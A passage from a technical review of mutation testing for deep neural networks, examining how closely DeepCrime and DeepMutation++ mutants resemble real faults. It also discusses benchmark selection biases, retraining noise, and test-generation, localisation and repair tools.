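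The number of components per fault is less certain than it looks, because it is counted from the benchmarks' own fixes, which include changes that their authors added. DeepFD and DeepLocalize share most of their sources, but DeepFD's faults have 3.2 components on average and DeepLocalize's have 2.5. The digit classifier with the typo shows how such a difference can arise. A change that affects several layers is also counted several times, and a developer who follows all the advice in a forum answer may change things that were not broken.

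Composite faults still appear under stricter standards. In DeepLocalize, DeepFD and Defects4ML, the 42 faults that met all four conditions averaged 2.1 components, compared with 2.5 for all the faults in those benchmarks. A tool that plants single faults therefore misses real composite faults, even if the benchmarks overstate how many components faults have.

To train their diagnosis tool, Cao and colleagues planted up to five types of fault in a single program. They added the faults one at a time, using a statistical test like DeepCrime's to check that each new fault had an effect. They chose the combinations at random, but real mistakes may tend to occur together. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest using the combinations found in real faults, which would also avoid the need to try every possible combination.

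### Which mistakes reach a benchmark

Even a perfectly reconstructed fault comes from an unusual sample of mistakes, because most of the programs in these benchmarks are small Keras classifiers. Of the 305 faults, 216 are in Keras programs and 218 involve classification. Jahangirova and colleagues identified 90 faults in programs that use well-known datasets, and 52 of these programs use MNIST. Another eight use the XOR function, which has only four possible inputs. Of the 30 networks that Wardat and colleagues took from Stack Overflow, half have fewer than 1,000 parameters and ten have no more than 35.

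A fault's effect depends on the program around it, so a study that takes its mutants from one set of programs and its real faults from another may measure the difference between the programs rather than between the mutants and the real faults. In *Repairing DNN Architecture*, for example, repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants. Jahangirova and colleagues attribute this to the mutants coming from more complex networks with larger datasets.

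About 84% of the faults come from Stack Overflow, partly because developers often upload a network to GitHub only once it works well, so their earlier mistakes never appear there. People tend to ask for help when something is obviously wrong, and they have to be able to describe it publicly. Several collections also favour popular questions. Wardat and colleagues required a minimum score, and Morovati and colleagues examined the highest-scoring posts first. This selection probably favours mistakes that many beginners make over those of an experienced team working with confidential data.

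The third filter is that somebody has to notice and fix the fault. As Jia and colleagues pointed out, a bug that barely changes accuracy is unlikely to enter any collection. Requiring faults to be reproducible then removes more of the mild ones. Jahangirova and colleagues propose recording developers' work while they build networks, which would capture mistakes that never reach a forum. They acknowledge that such studies would be very expensive, and even a full record would reveal a silent fault only if someone recognised it later.

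Because of this, these benchmarks can only show whether mutants resemble noticeable mistakes in small classifiers, mostly written in Keras. They provide little evidence about a large system trained on subtly biased data. The filters may also make mutants look more realistic than they are, because DeepCrime discards mutants that its tests can't detect, just as the collections omit faults that nobody noticed.

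Changes made by benchmark authors could have a similar effect. Jahangirova and colleagues compare filling in the gaps of a forum post to mutating a program by hand. When benchmark authors reduce the number of epochs, swap activation functions or remove training data, they make the same kinds of change as DeepCrime. Comparing DeepCrime's mutants with such faults partly compares one set of planted faults with another, which probably favours pre-training mutants over edits to trained weights.

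A weak resemblance is also hard to interpret, since the mutant may be unrealistic or the reconstruction may be poor. Similar results on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than they would be if the benchmarks did not share many of their sources. Jahangirova and colleagues have published their verdict on each fault, so researchers can check whether a result holds for the faithful faults alone. But at most 17 faults outside SFData are realistic and stable, so this check could detect only large differences.

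## Measuring whether mutants behave like real faults

Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with 86 real faults. They believe theirs is the first study to compare pre-training and post-training mutants with real developers' mistakes. Only 17 faults pass the strictest checks on the benchmarks, so some of the 86 "real" faults are partly artificial.

### How the comparison worked

The faults come from CleanML (19), DeepFD (25), DeepLocalize (18) and defect4ML (24). Ahmed and colleagues kept only classification faults in Keras or TensorFlow programs that ran under Python 3.8 and came with data for evaluation. They left out SFData because its faults crash the program, and TFBugs2018 because its software was too old.

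For each fault, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train the corrected version five times. These networks are the originals.
2. Train the faulty version five times. For a program fault, this means the faulty program with the correct data. For a data fault, it means the same program with the uncleaned data.
3. Apply DeepCrime to the corrected version and train every resulting mutant five times.
4. Apply DeepMutation++ to the five originals, without any retraining.
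5. Calculate how often each test input kills each mutant and how often it kills the faulty version, using the same originals both times.

With five trainings, a killing probability can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This is coarse, given that the confidence intervals were wide even with DeepCrime's usual 20 trainings.

DeepMutation++ treats every edited network as a separate mutant, and its results depend on how much it edits. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used two settings. In the default setting, they applied each operator five times to every original with the tool's standard configuration. In the graded setting, they applied each operator once at each of five mutation ratios from 0.01 to 1.0. At 1.0, the operator changes every weight or neuron it can reach. They left out MuFF because it has only two operators, so their results for post-training mutation cover only DeepMutation++.

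### Coupling strength and behavioural similarity

Let *M*(*t*) be the probability that test input *t* kills the mutant and *F*(*t*) the probability that it kills the faulty version. Ahmed and colleagues use two measures of realism, coupling strength (CS) and behavioural similarity (IoU, for "intersection over union"):

CS = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ *M*(*t*)

IoU = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*))

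The sums run over all test inputs. For example, a test set might have four inputs with these killing probabilities:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

CS is 1.4 / 1.8, or 0.78, and IoU is 1.4 / 3.0, or 0.47. Input 4 exposes the fault but never kills the mutant, so it lowers IoU but doesn't affect CS, which is computed only from inputs that kill the mutant.

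The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two inputs always kill a mutant and no others ever do, while the real fault always causes failures on those two and on 98 others. CS is 2 / 2 = 1, but IoU is 2 / 100 = 0.02. This mutant is an excellent goal for writing tests, because any test that kills it also exposes the fault. But it is nearly useless as a substitute for the fault in an experiment, because 98 of the 100 inputs that expose the fault never kill it.

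A high CS can also come entirely from the fault. DeepFD's digit classifier with the misplaced rescaling was right only 10% of the time, according to the developer who posted it. Nearly every input exposes a fault like that, so almost any mutant will have a CS of about 0.9 or more. Ahmed and colleagues found a high CS and a low IoU for this fault and two others, particularly with the post-training mutants.

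IoU has the opposite weakness of depending heavily on the amount of damage. If a mutant's killing probabilities add up to 2 and the fault's add up to 100, IoU cannot exceed 0.02, even if the mutant fails on exactly the same inputs as the fault. In the later TensorMutation experiments, random weight edits of a suitable size resembled real faults about twice as much as DeepMutation++'s edits, which suggests that size alone matters a lot.

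A CS of 1 means that every input is at least as likely to expose the fault as to kill the mutant, but both probabilities may be small. If an input has a probability of 0.2 of doing each, the formula counts this as a complete match, although the input exposes the fault in only one training run out of five. Ahmed and colleagues describe CS as the probability that an input that kills the mutant also detects the fault, which isn't quite right.

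### Pre-training mutants came closer to the real faults

For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the median CS and median IoU of the pre-training mutants and of the mutants from each post-training setting. The table shows for how many faults each group had the highest median.

| Collection | Faults | CS: pre-training | CS: post-training, default | CS: post-training, graded | IoU: pre-training | IoU: post-training, default | IoU: post-training, graded |
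|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 86 | 56 | 9 | 21 | 64 | 1 | 21 |

Pre-training mutants came first for 56 faults on CS and 64 on IoU, compared with the roughly 29 expected if the three groups were equally realistic. Their lead was smallest on DeepLocalize, where they had the highest median CS for fewer than half of the faults.

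These counts include ties, which Ahmed and colleagues awarded to the pre-training mutants. They justified this by noting that pre-training mutation more often produces a few mutants with an exceptionally high CS. That is a reason to value those few mutants, but it doesn't justify counting an equal median as a win.

The significance tests do not use the tie rule, so they are better evidence. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the faults by the size of the difference between two medians. The effect size *r* is the share of the total rank that favours pre-training mutants minus the share that favours the others. An *r* of 0 would mean no advantage, and an *r* of 1 would mean pre-training mutants did better on every fault.

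| Pre-training mutants compared with | *r* for CS | *r* for IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, default setting | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| Post-training, graded setting | 0.467 | 0.623 |

All four differences were significant at *p* < 0.001. The smallest effect size was 0.467, which means that about 73% of the total rank favoured the pre-training mutants. The two post-training settings did not differ significantly on either measure.

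The *p*-values are somewhat too small, because the test treats the 86 faults as independent even though the four collections contain material copied from one another. A dataset with 979 training examples appears in three of the collections, as does one with 13. The effects are large enough that correcting for this overlap would probably not change which approach performs best.

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at faults for which post-training mutants had the higher median. They argue that most of these are not real exceptions, because the best pre-training mutants were as good as or better than the best post-training ones. For two faults, one from DeepLocalize and one from defect4ML, post-training mutants had the higher median on both measures, but the most realistic mutants were still pre-training ones. However, a tester can pick out the best mutants only by comparing them with the real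 fault. For a tester who doesn't have that fault, the median is a better guide to how realistic a mutant is likely to be.

### When every network gets everything right

For seven of the 86 faults, both measures were close to zero, mostly because the networks' accuracy left nothing to compare.

| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| DeepFD 23 | With only 20 examples to train on, every pre-training mutant reached perfect accuracy, while the faulty version stayed at about 60% |
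| DeepFD 24 | The original and the faulty version were both perfect |
| DeepFD 34 | Accuracy was always perfect, and only the loss differed |
| DeepLocalize 31 | The classes were so unbalanced that the original, the faulty version and the mutants all had the same accuracy and loss |
| DeepFD 10, DeepLocalize 10 and defect4ML 68 | The fault lowered accuracy, but almost every mutant was as perfect as the original |

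The last three use the same synthetic dataset of 20,000 examples, which appears to be the one made of rows of ones and rows of zeros. A network can separate those even with badly damaged training, so its mutants rarely fail.

Several of these cases are presumably ties at zero, which the tie rule counts as wins for pre-training mutants. If all seven were ties, excluding them would lower the win rate only slightly, from 65% to 62% (49 of 79) on CS and from 74% to 72% (57 of 79) on IoU.

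Saturated accuracy can also put pre-training mutants at a disadvantage. DeepCrime keeps a mutant only if its statistical test detects a difference from the original. On two CleanML datasets, overfitting kept accuracy so constant that the test left Ahmed and colleagues with only a small subset of the possible mutants. They think the apparent advantage of post-training mutants in such cases comes from this shortage.

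When accuracy did not vary, they let DeepCrime compare the networks' loss instead. The loss can change while every answer stays correct, for example if a network becomes less confident. This let them keep some cases they would otherwise have lost, including two faults in networks that learn Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Both faults had median CS and IoU in the top quarter of the scale. Those scores are hard to interpret because Ahmed and colleagues report perfect accuracy for all the networks involved, yet define killing probability by counting wrong answers.

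They conclude that researchers should check a network before mutating it, much as an ordinary mutation tool first checks that the original program passes its tests. If the network's accuracy never changes or its test data are trivial, researchers can't learn anything about the mutants from a low score.

### Data faults

The mutants matched the CleanML faults worst. CS and IoU were lower than for program faults with every method Ahmed and colleagues used to make the mutants, and pre-training mutants had a smaller lead. IoU stayed below 0.4, and no mutant came close to a perfect match, although a few did for program faults.

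Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operators, and the list of faults supports that explanation. Of the 19 data faults, six are missing values, five are outliers, four are duplicates and four are inconsistent entries. DeepCrime's data operators mislabel items, delete them, unbalance the classes, add noise or make two classes overlap. None of them removes individual values or creates inconsistent entries, such as two spellings of the same company name. The noise operator comes closest to creating outliers. The overlap operator duplicates items but gives the copies the wrong label.

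The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether DeepCrime's data operators do what they were meant to do. The 19 faults include neither wrong labels nor too little data, the problems that developers interviewed for the taxonomy complained about most, and DeepCrime can imitate both.

The low scores may also arise because some data faults barely affect a network. Cleaning data often makes no reliable difference to a classifier, as CleanML found for outliers. The inputs that seem to expose such a fault will largely be ones on which the network is unreliable anyway, so even a realistic mutation operator could not reproduce the pattern consistently.

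### Which operators came closest

Four of DeepCrime's 24 operators did not apply to any of the 86 faults, and two others applied to fewer than 15, too few for a stable ranking. Ahmed and colleagues ranked the remaining 18 alongside the eight DeepMutation++ operators. They calculated each operator's median for each fault, then used the median of those values as the operator's score.

On CS, most of the 18 pre-training operators scored above 0.50. The top three, at about 0.60, were removing the validation data, changing the batch size and removing the biases from a layer. The best post-training operator, neuron effect blocking, scored about 0.50, similar to the worst pre-training operators. The operators that remove, add or duplicate layers scored lowest in both settings.

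All IoU scores were low. Pre-training operators ranged from about 0.15, for changing how the starting weights are set, to about 0.25, for changing the dropout rate. The best post-training operator, neuron activation inverse, scored 0.17 or 0.18, depending on the setting. Ahmed and colleagues write that the dominance of pre-training mutants in IoU holds for every pre-training operator, but by these figures neuron activation inverse scored higher than the worst pre-training operator.

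At the better method's IoU of 0.25, a mutant and a real fault that each failed on 100 inputs would share only 40 of them. At 0.15, they would share about 26. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues used the same 86 faults in their 2026 study of selective mutation. On the three collections they used to choose operators, the medians for DeepCrime's operators were again low, typically about 0.15 to 0.30. Some individual mutants exceeded 0.6, but no operator produced such mutants consistently.

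Ojdanic and colleagues found that randomly chosen mutants had an average Ochiai similarity of 0.41 to ordinary Java faults. In the example with 40 shared inputs out of 100, the Ochiai similarity is 0.40, so a typical mutant from DeepCrime's best operator seems to be about as realistic as a random mutant of a Java program. The comparison is rough because the two scores diverge when the mutant and the fault fail on different numbers of inputs.

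The rankings on the two measures have little in common. Removing the validation data ranked at the top on CS and in the middle on IoU, while changing the dropout rate ranked in the middle on CS and at the top on IoU. Changing the starting weights was among the better operators on CS but last among the pre-training operators on IoU. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a reason to use a varied set of operators. It is also odd that removing the validation data and changing the dropout rate ranked at the top on either measure, because they were the only two operators that never produced a killable mutant in DeepCrime's own evaluation.

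### The part that retraining may play

One possible explanation, which has little to do with realism, is that chance in training favours pre-training mutants. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have affected the scores, but they did not test this more serious possibility, which is an inference from the design of their experiment.

The faulty networks and the pre-training mutants both come from new training runs, whereas the post-training mutants are edited copies of the original networks. Retraining alone can give an unreliable input, such as a blurry digit, a killing probability above zero for both the real fault and the pre-training mutant, which makes the two look similar. A post-training mutant keeps the original's correct answer on that input unless the edit changes it.

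One could measure how much this matters by retraining the correct program, treating the new networks as a mutant, and computing their CS and IoU with the real fault. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor the later study by Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues describes such a control. Tambon and colleagues compared unmutated networks with one another, but only to see how often DeepCrime's test would yield a kill, not whether two sets of these networks fail on the same inputs.

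A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect. It uses 15 networks trained from the same correct program, with five labelled as originals, five as a "mutant" and five as a "real fault". If the program gets each test input right in half of its trainings, independently each time, the expected scores over many inputs are a CS of about 0.67 and an IoU of about 0.51. If it gets each input right in 90% of its trainings, they are about 0.33 and 0.20.

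So two faultless copies could have an IoU of 0.20, which is in the middle of the range Ahmed and colleagues found for pre-training operators. This doesn't show that their scores are all noise. Real test sets also contain many inputs that a network almost always gets right, which lower the figures. But without a control, we can't tell how much of an IoU of 0.20 reflects realism. A post-training edit that changed nothing would score zero, because it would never disagree with its original.

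The amount of noise depends on the network. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 many times. Its accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points, but two networks from different runs disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Since the runs are about equally accurate, the first network is right and the second wrong in at most half of these disagreements, so the average killing probability without any fault could be as high as 0.05. If a real fault then lowered the network's accuracy by two points, the average might rise to 0.07, and most of what looked like the fault's pattern would be noise. The noise would be far smaller on a good digit classifier, and it would hardly matter for a fault that ruins the network.

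The operator rankings somewhat support this explanation. A mutant whose mutation has no effect would still fail on a few unreliable inputs after retraining, and a model with a harmful real fault would usually fail on those inputs at least as often. The harmless mutant would therefore have a high CS and an unremarkable IoU, which is what Ahmed and colleagues found for removing the validation data. Removing biases, which also ranked in the top three on CS, was killable on only one of the four systems where Humbatova and colleagues tried it.

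Removing validation data is especially suspicious because the network doesn't learn from them. They can influence training indirectly, for instance if the program stops training when its results on them no longer improve. But the operator that changes the patience setting for early stopping applied to only one of the 86 faults, so few of the programs can have used early stopping. Alternatively, the held-out examples may have gone back into the training set, giving the mutant more training data than the original.

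The dropout rate result fits less well. Noise doesn't obviously explain why this operator would lead on IoU but not on CS, and a very high dropout rate could seriously harm a small network. Humbatova and colleagues had tried the operator on only two systems. It also applied to only 30 of the 86 faults, while some other operators applied to 85, so its lead may partly reflect which programs have dropout layers.

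#### Fixed seeds

Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine settings such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If this kept each mutant's training close to that of its original, the mutant and the real fault would have little noise in common.

Using the same seed is unlikely to remove random variation between the original network and the mutant once a mutation has changed the training. Summers and Dinneen trained two networks with identical settings, except that one initial weight differed by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both ended up at about 90%, but over many repetitions, this change produced roughly as much variation between networks as using different seeds did.

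Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same sensitivity with a different method. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then checked whether the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, a sign that the networks had reached different solutions. Changing a single weight early in training reliably caused this, while the same change later had much less effect. A mutation made before training acts from the beginning, when training is most sensitive.

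Seeds also can't control the small rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor varies the order of its calculations. Researchers can switch this behaviour off, but the calculations then run somewhat slower. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, these rounding differences alone made two networks disagree on 10.5% of the images.

Still, fixed seeds may have helped with some of the 86 faults. Kwok and colleagues found that wide and shallow networks are more stable, and Summers and Dinneen found no such instability in single-layer networks. All the CleanML faults use a three-layer network, and many of the other programs are small too.

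#### Discarding mutants that the test cannot detect

A better objection is that DeepCrime should have discarded the harmless mutants. When Tambon and colleagues applied its test to two groups of unmutated networks, it declared a kill in only 6% of comparisons. At that rate, the tool would wrongly keep about two harmless mutants if it tried one on each of 30 programs. The score for removing the validation data is based on at least 30 faults. If the tool applied its test to all these mutants, most of them must have had a real effect on accuracy, and the operator was more harmful here than in DeepCrime's original evaluation.

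This would be a good answer to the claim that the top operators have no effect. But it doesn't remove the noise from mutants that do have an effect, because the test uses only average accuracy. A mutant can pass because the planted fault makes it fail on a few hundred inputs, even if retraining makes it fail on several hundred others.

The filter also makes the comparison less even. DeepMutation++ removes badly damaged mutants but keeps harmless ones, such as a network that has lost only a dropout layer. No test input kills such a mutant, so it lowers the post-training medians. On the synthetic data that nearly every mutant classified perfectly, Ahmed and colleagues recorded mutants like this as having a CS of zero, although the formula gives zero divided by zero. Requiring both tools' mutants to pass the same check would remove this difference.

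Noise alone can't explain the highest IoUs, however. Even on inputs that a network gets right only half the time, two faultless copies would have an IoU of about 0.5, and some pre-training mutants came close to 1 on program faults. In a few of these cases, the fault and the mutant may both have left a network that had learned nothing. Other mutants probably reproduce the developer's mistake, since several of the faults consist only of training for an unsuitable number of epochs, and DeepCrime has an operator that changes that number.

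Pre-training mutants therefore seem likely to be closer to these faults than DeepMutation++'s edits are, but the size of the gap and the ranking of the operators are much less certain. The missing control, retraining the 24 correct programs five more times, would resolve much of this uncertainty and add only 120 training runs. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues generated 4,939 pre-training mutants for the 24 defect4ML faults and trained each one five times, which took nearly 25,000 runs.

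## Choosing mutants for a purpose and a budget

Retraining every mutant probably makes the mutants somewhat more realistic, but it takes far more computation than editing a trained network. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on what the mutants are for.

### Judging a test set

A tester can find out which of two test sets is better by running both on the same mutants and comparing the scores. Predicting what share of a network's faults a test set will detect is harder. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) try to predict this share from the mutation score, using mutants from DeepMutation++, which take little compute to generate.

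Their faults are groups of training images that a network misclassifies, not developers' mistakes. They use another image-recognition network to group images with similar features, and they assume that similar errors have the same cause. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one misclassified image from that group. By this definition, a digit classifier had 307 faults, and a network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, had 3,118.

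The method works as follows:

1. Edit the trained network to make mutants, and discard those that are badly damaged or that no training image kills.
2. Draw many subsets of the training data, from small to large, with 300 of each size.
3. Calculate each subset's mutation score and the share of faults it detects.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the score.
5. Calculate the score of a new test set and read the predicted share off the curve.

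The last step needs no labels, because it only compares each mutant's answers with the original network's. A tester can therefore check whether a set of images is good enough before paying people to label it.

Across eight pairings of a network with an image dataset, the predictions were typically off by 9 percentage points. Most were slightly too low, which is the safer direction. Two rival measures, one based on how unusual the test images are and the other on how widely they cover the possible inputs, were typically off by 17 and 18 points.

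Unrealistic mutants can therefore predict well, but only after they are calibrated on each network. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to 20% of the faults on a network that reads house numbers and 80% on one that recognises clothes.

The definition of the mutation score also affects how closely it tracks fault detection. DeepMutation's count of killed classes had a rank correlation with fault detection of at least 0.98 on every network. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 for the traditional score, in which one wrong answer kills a mutant, and was below 0.1 for the average share of mutants that each input kills. Humbatova and colleagues used that average to score DeepMutation++ in 2021, which is another reason to distrust their comparison of its sensitivity with DeepCrime's.

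Test set size probably explains part of TEASMA's success. A larger subset kills more mutants and also contains more kinds of error, whether or not the two are otherwise related. All four measures that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried had nearly perfect rank correlations with fault detection on the training data, including one that doesn't use the network at all. In ordinary software, most of the correlation between killing mutants and detecting faults disappeared when Papadakis and colleagues compared test suites of equal size. A prediction based only on the number of images would show how much the mutants add, but the TEASMA comparison doesn't include one.

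The prediction concerns the errors that one finished network makes on inputs like those it trained on, not the chance of catching a mislabelled dataset or a bad learning rate. I see little reason to use retrained mutants for this prediction.

### Generating new tests

A program that writes tests can also use mutants as targets. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. The tool starts with a DeepCrime mutant that the existing tests fail to kill and repeatedly alters test inputs, keeping those that the original networks get right and the mutated ones get wrong. It also favours inputs that differ from those it has already found. To keep a handwritten digit looking like a digit, it stores the image as a set of curves and moves the points that shape them, so the strokes change smoothly.

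The new inputs increased the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. Riccio and colleagues then hid one mutant at a time and generated tests from the others. The enlarged test set killed the hidden mutant 82% of the time, so the tests could also detect mutants they weren't generated to kill. But the hidden mutants also came from DeepCrime, and the experiment doesn't show how often such tests would expose a real fault.

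DeepCrime's mutants are probably better targets than DeepMutation++'s, given their higher coupling strength, although retraining noise may account for some of that lead.

### Comparing tools that find and repair faults

Unrealistic mutants can make a tool that is worse on real faults score higher in a comparison. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, ran the same tools on both DeepCrime mutants and real faults, so readers can check whether the two sets rank the tools differently.

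They began with 850 published mutants and kept those that the test data killed. They excluded data faults, which the tools don't address, and mutants that performed almost as well as the original or far worse. They then picked one of the remaining mutants at random for each combination of operator and system, which left 25. The nine real faults are those the same team had kept from DeepFD's benchmark in 2023.

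A localisation tool examines a badly performing program and lists what might be wrong with it. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor training for known symptoms, Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training it, and DeepFD uses classifiers trained on mutants. The study also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model, using a short prompt with no examples. Because DeepDiagnosis did not run on every system, this part of the study used only 13 of the mutants.

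A badly performing program can often be fixed in several ways. Kim and colleagues therefore searched for alternative fixes by changing one setting at a time, training each candidate ten times and keeping any that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per mutant and 28 per real fault. The table shows recall, the share of the faults in the correct answer that a tool identified, first with the known fix as the only correct answer and then with whichever fix is closest to the tool's output.

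| Tool | Mutants, known fix | Real faults, known fix | Mutants, any fix | Real faults, any fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

With all fixes allowed, the tools rank the same on mutants and real faults. With only the known fix allowed, DeepFD, Neuralint and UMLAUT are indistinguishable on the mutants, but DeepFD is far ahead of the other two on real faults. If false alarms count as well, DeepFD ranks fourth on the mutants and second on the real faults.

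The recall figures themselves don't carry over from mutants to real faults. UMLAUT identified about a third of the faults in mutants but only a ninth of those in real programs. This is partly because each mutant contains one planted fault, whereas the real programs had 2.7 on average, so a tool that makes one correct suggestion gets 100% recall on a mutant but perhaps a third of that on a real program. DeepFD's lead on the real faults may also be partly because they come from a benchmark that its own developers assembled.

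Repair tools change a program's settings to make it perform better. Kim and colleagues compared three language models with AutoTrainer, which applies standard remedies for training problems, with two advanced search methods (HEBO and BOHB), and with random search. They ran these tools on 21 mutants because trials on the other four took too long. The next table gives median repair scores calculated from the published averages. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the repair was as good as the known fix.

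| Tool | Mutants | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Random search | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| BOHB | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| HEBO | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.24 | 0.83 |

AutoTrainer's medians cover only the ten mutants and five real faults for which it produced a result.

Every language model scores far higher than every other tool on the mutants, but only GPT-4 still does so on the real faults, where random search and BOHB do about as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Nine real faults are too few to rank tools with such close scores, but anyone who tested only on mutants would have concluded that random search was about half as good as a language model.

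The mutants come from larger networks with more settings to search, which probably explains most of this. The language models also had the unusual advantage that they were, in effect, recommending good settings for a familiar task. Their prompt left out the faulty settings, because including them in an earlier version had made little difference. The 21 mutants of four systems therefore gave the language models only four distinct problems, and GPT-4's repairs scored the same on all eight mutants of the gaze network.

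Localisation tools did worse on real faults than on mutants, while most of the repair tools other than the language models did better on real faults. No single correction can therefore convert results on mutants into results on real faults. A comparison of tools should include both mutants and real faults and report the results separately, even if only a few real faults are available.

### What editing and grouping save

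In the MuFF study, editing trained networks produced mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime did. Ahmed and colleagues cite a larger difference from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, 123 hours versus 49 minutes, which is a factor of about 150 on one small network. The two ratios measure different things because MuFF searches for suitable mutants and checks their stability, while the 49 minutes cover DeepMutation++'s entire mutation analysis, including running the test inputs.

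Mutation testing normally runs the test set on every mutant. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) presents DM#, a tool that reduces this work by testing one mutant from each group of similar ones.

DM# first runs every mutant on a handful of test inputs, usually one from each class. For each of the network's outputs, this gives a short series of numbers, one per input. A Fourier transform breaks the series into waves of different frequencies, and DM# compares two mutants by the strengths of these waves. It compares them on the output where they differ most, because a small edit may affect only one class. After grouping the mutants, DM# picks one at random from each group, runs it on the full test set and assigns its result to the rest of the group.

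On ten networks, this reduced the number of mutants tested by 36% and the testing time by 28% (range 12% to 47%), while changing the mutation score by only 0.72% on average. When Ghanbari and Tavakkol grouped mutants by their raw outputs instead, the error was 24 times larger. This is surprising because the wave strengths come from those same outputs and contain less information.

Testing a random 75% of the mutants is much simpler. It saved 36% of the time, with an average error of 8.5%, but two networks that process text distort these averages. On those two, random selection saved 69% of the time, although leaving out a quarter of the mutants should save only about a quarter of the time. On the eight image networks, it saved 28% with an error of 3.2%, while DM# saved 25% with an error of 0.5%. DM# is clearly more accurate, but a tester who can tolerate an error of 3% has little need for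 it.

DM# needs finished mutants, so it saves no training time. Ghanbari and Tavakkol expect it to work on retrained mutants but tested it only on edited ones.

### Training only the more promising mutants

With retrained mutants, the real saving comes from not training the less useful ones. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues choose them by resistance and realism. They measure realism by IoU and define resistance as

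(1 − *S*) × (1 − *C*).

Here *S* is the mutant's average killing probability over all test inputs, and *C* is the average killing probability, across all mutants, of the inputs that kill this one. If *S* is 0.2 and *C* is 0.3, the mutant's resistance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

The formula gives zero to a mutant that no input kills, but it doesn't exclude harmless mutants that fail on a few inputs because of retraining noise. Such a mutant has a very low *S*, so its resistance can be high unless the same inputs kill many other mutants.

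Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues calculated both scores for mutants of 62 programs with real faults, from CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize. They sorted the mutants into 123 families, such as mutants that lose 5% to 15% of their training data. They called a mutant good if it reached the median for its collection on both scores. Between a fifth and a quarter of the mutants were good, close to the quarter expected if resistance and realism were unrelated. They kept the 51 families in which at least 25% of the mutants were good.

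They then applied this selection to the 24 faults from defect4ML, which they had not used to choose the families.

| | All mutants | Selected mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mutants | 4,939 | 2,194 |
| Share that were good | 22.1% | 26.6% |

The median resistance and realism barely changed. The selection cuts training by 56%, but the remaining mutants are only slightly better. A random choice of 2,194 mutants would have cut training just as much and contained about 485 good ones, compared with about 584 in the selection. The full set had about 1,090, so the selection discarded nearly half of the good mutants.

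This modest gain may be overstated, because defect4ML includes some faults from DeepLocalize, one of the collections used to make the selection. The selection also drops the operator that changes the number of epochs, although four of the nine real faults that Kim and colleagues used involve an unsuitable number of epochs. A family of mutants that is usually poor can still contain the one closest to a particular bug.

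A tester who can't run every mutant might as well start with the selected families, since that list is already available. But for a tester who wants to imitate a particular kind of mistake, it makes more sense to choose the operator that produces it.

### A budget for a model that trains in one hour

The table assumes that each training run takes an hour on one machine and that mutants take as long to train as the original. It includes the time to train the original networks but not the time for testing. The last two rows use the average number of mutants per defect4ML fault, before and after selection.

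| Plan | Trainings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one trained network with DeepMutation++ | 1 | 1 hour |
| Edit 20 trained networks with MuFF | 20 | 20 hours |
| Ten DeepCrime mutants at fixed settings, five trainings each | 55 | 2.3 days |
| The same ten mutants, 20 trainings each | 220 | 9.2 days |
| Ten DeepCrime operators, searching six settings each | 1,220 | 51 days |
| All 206 mutants for a typical fault, five trainings each | 1,035 | 43 days |
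| The 91 selected mutants, five trainings each | 460 | 19 days |

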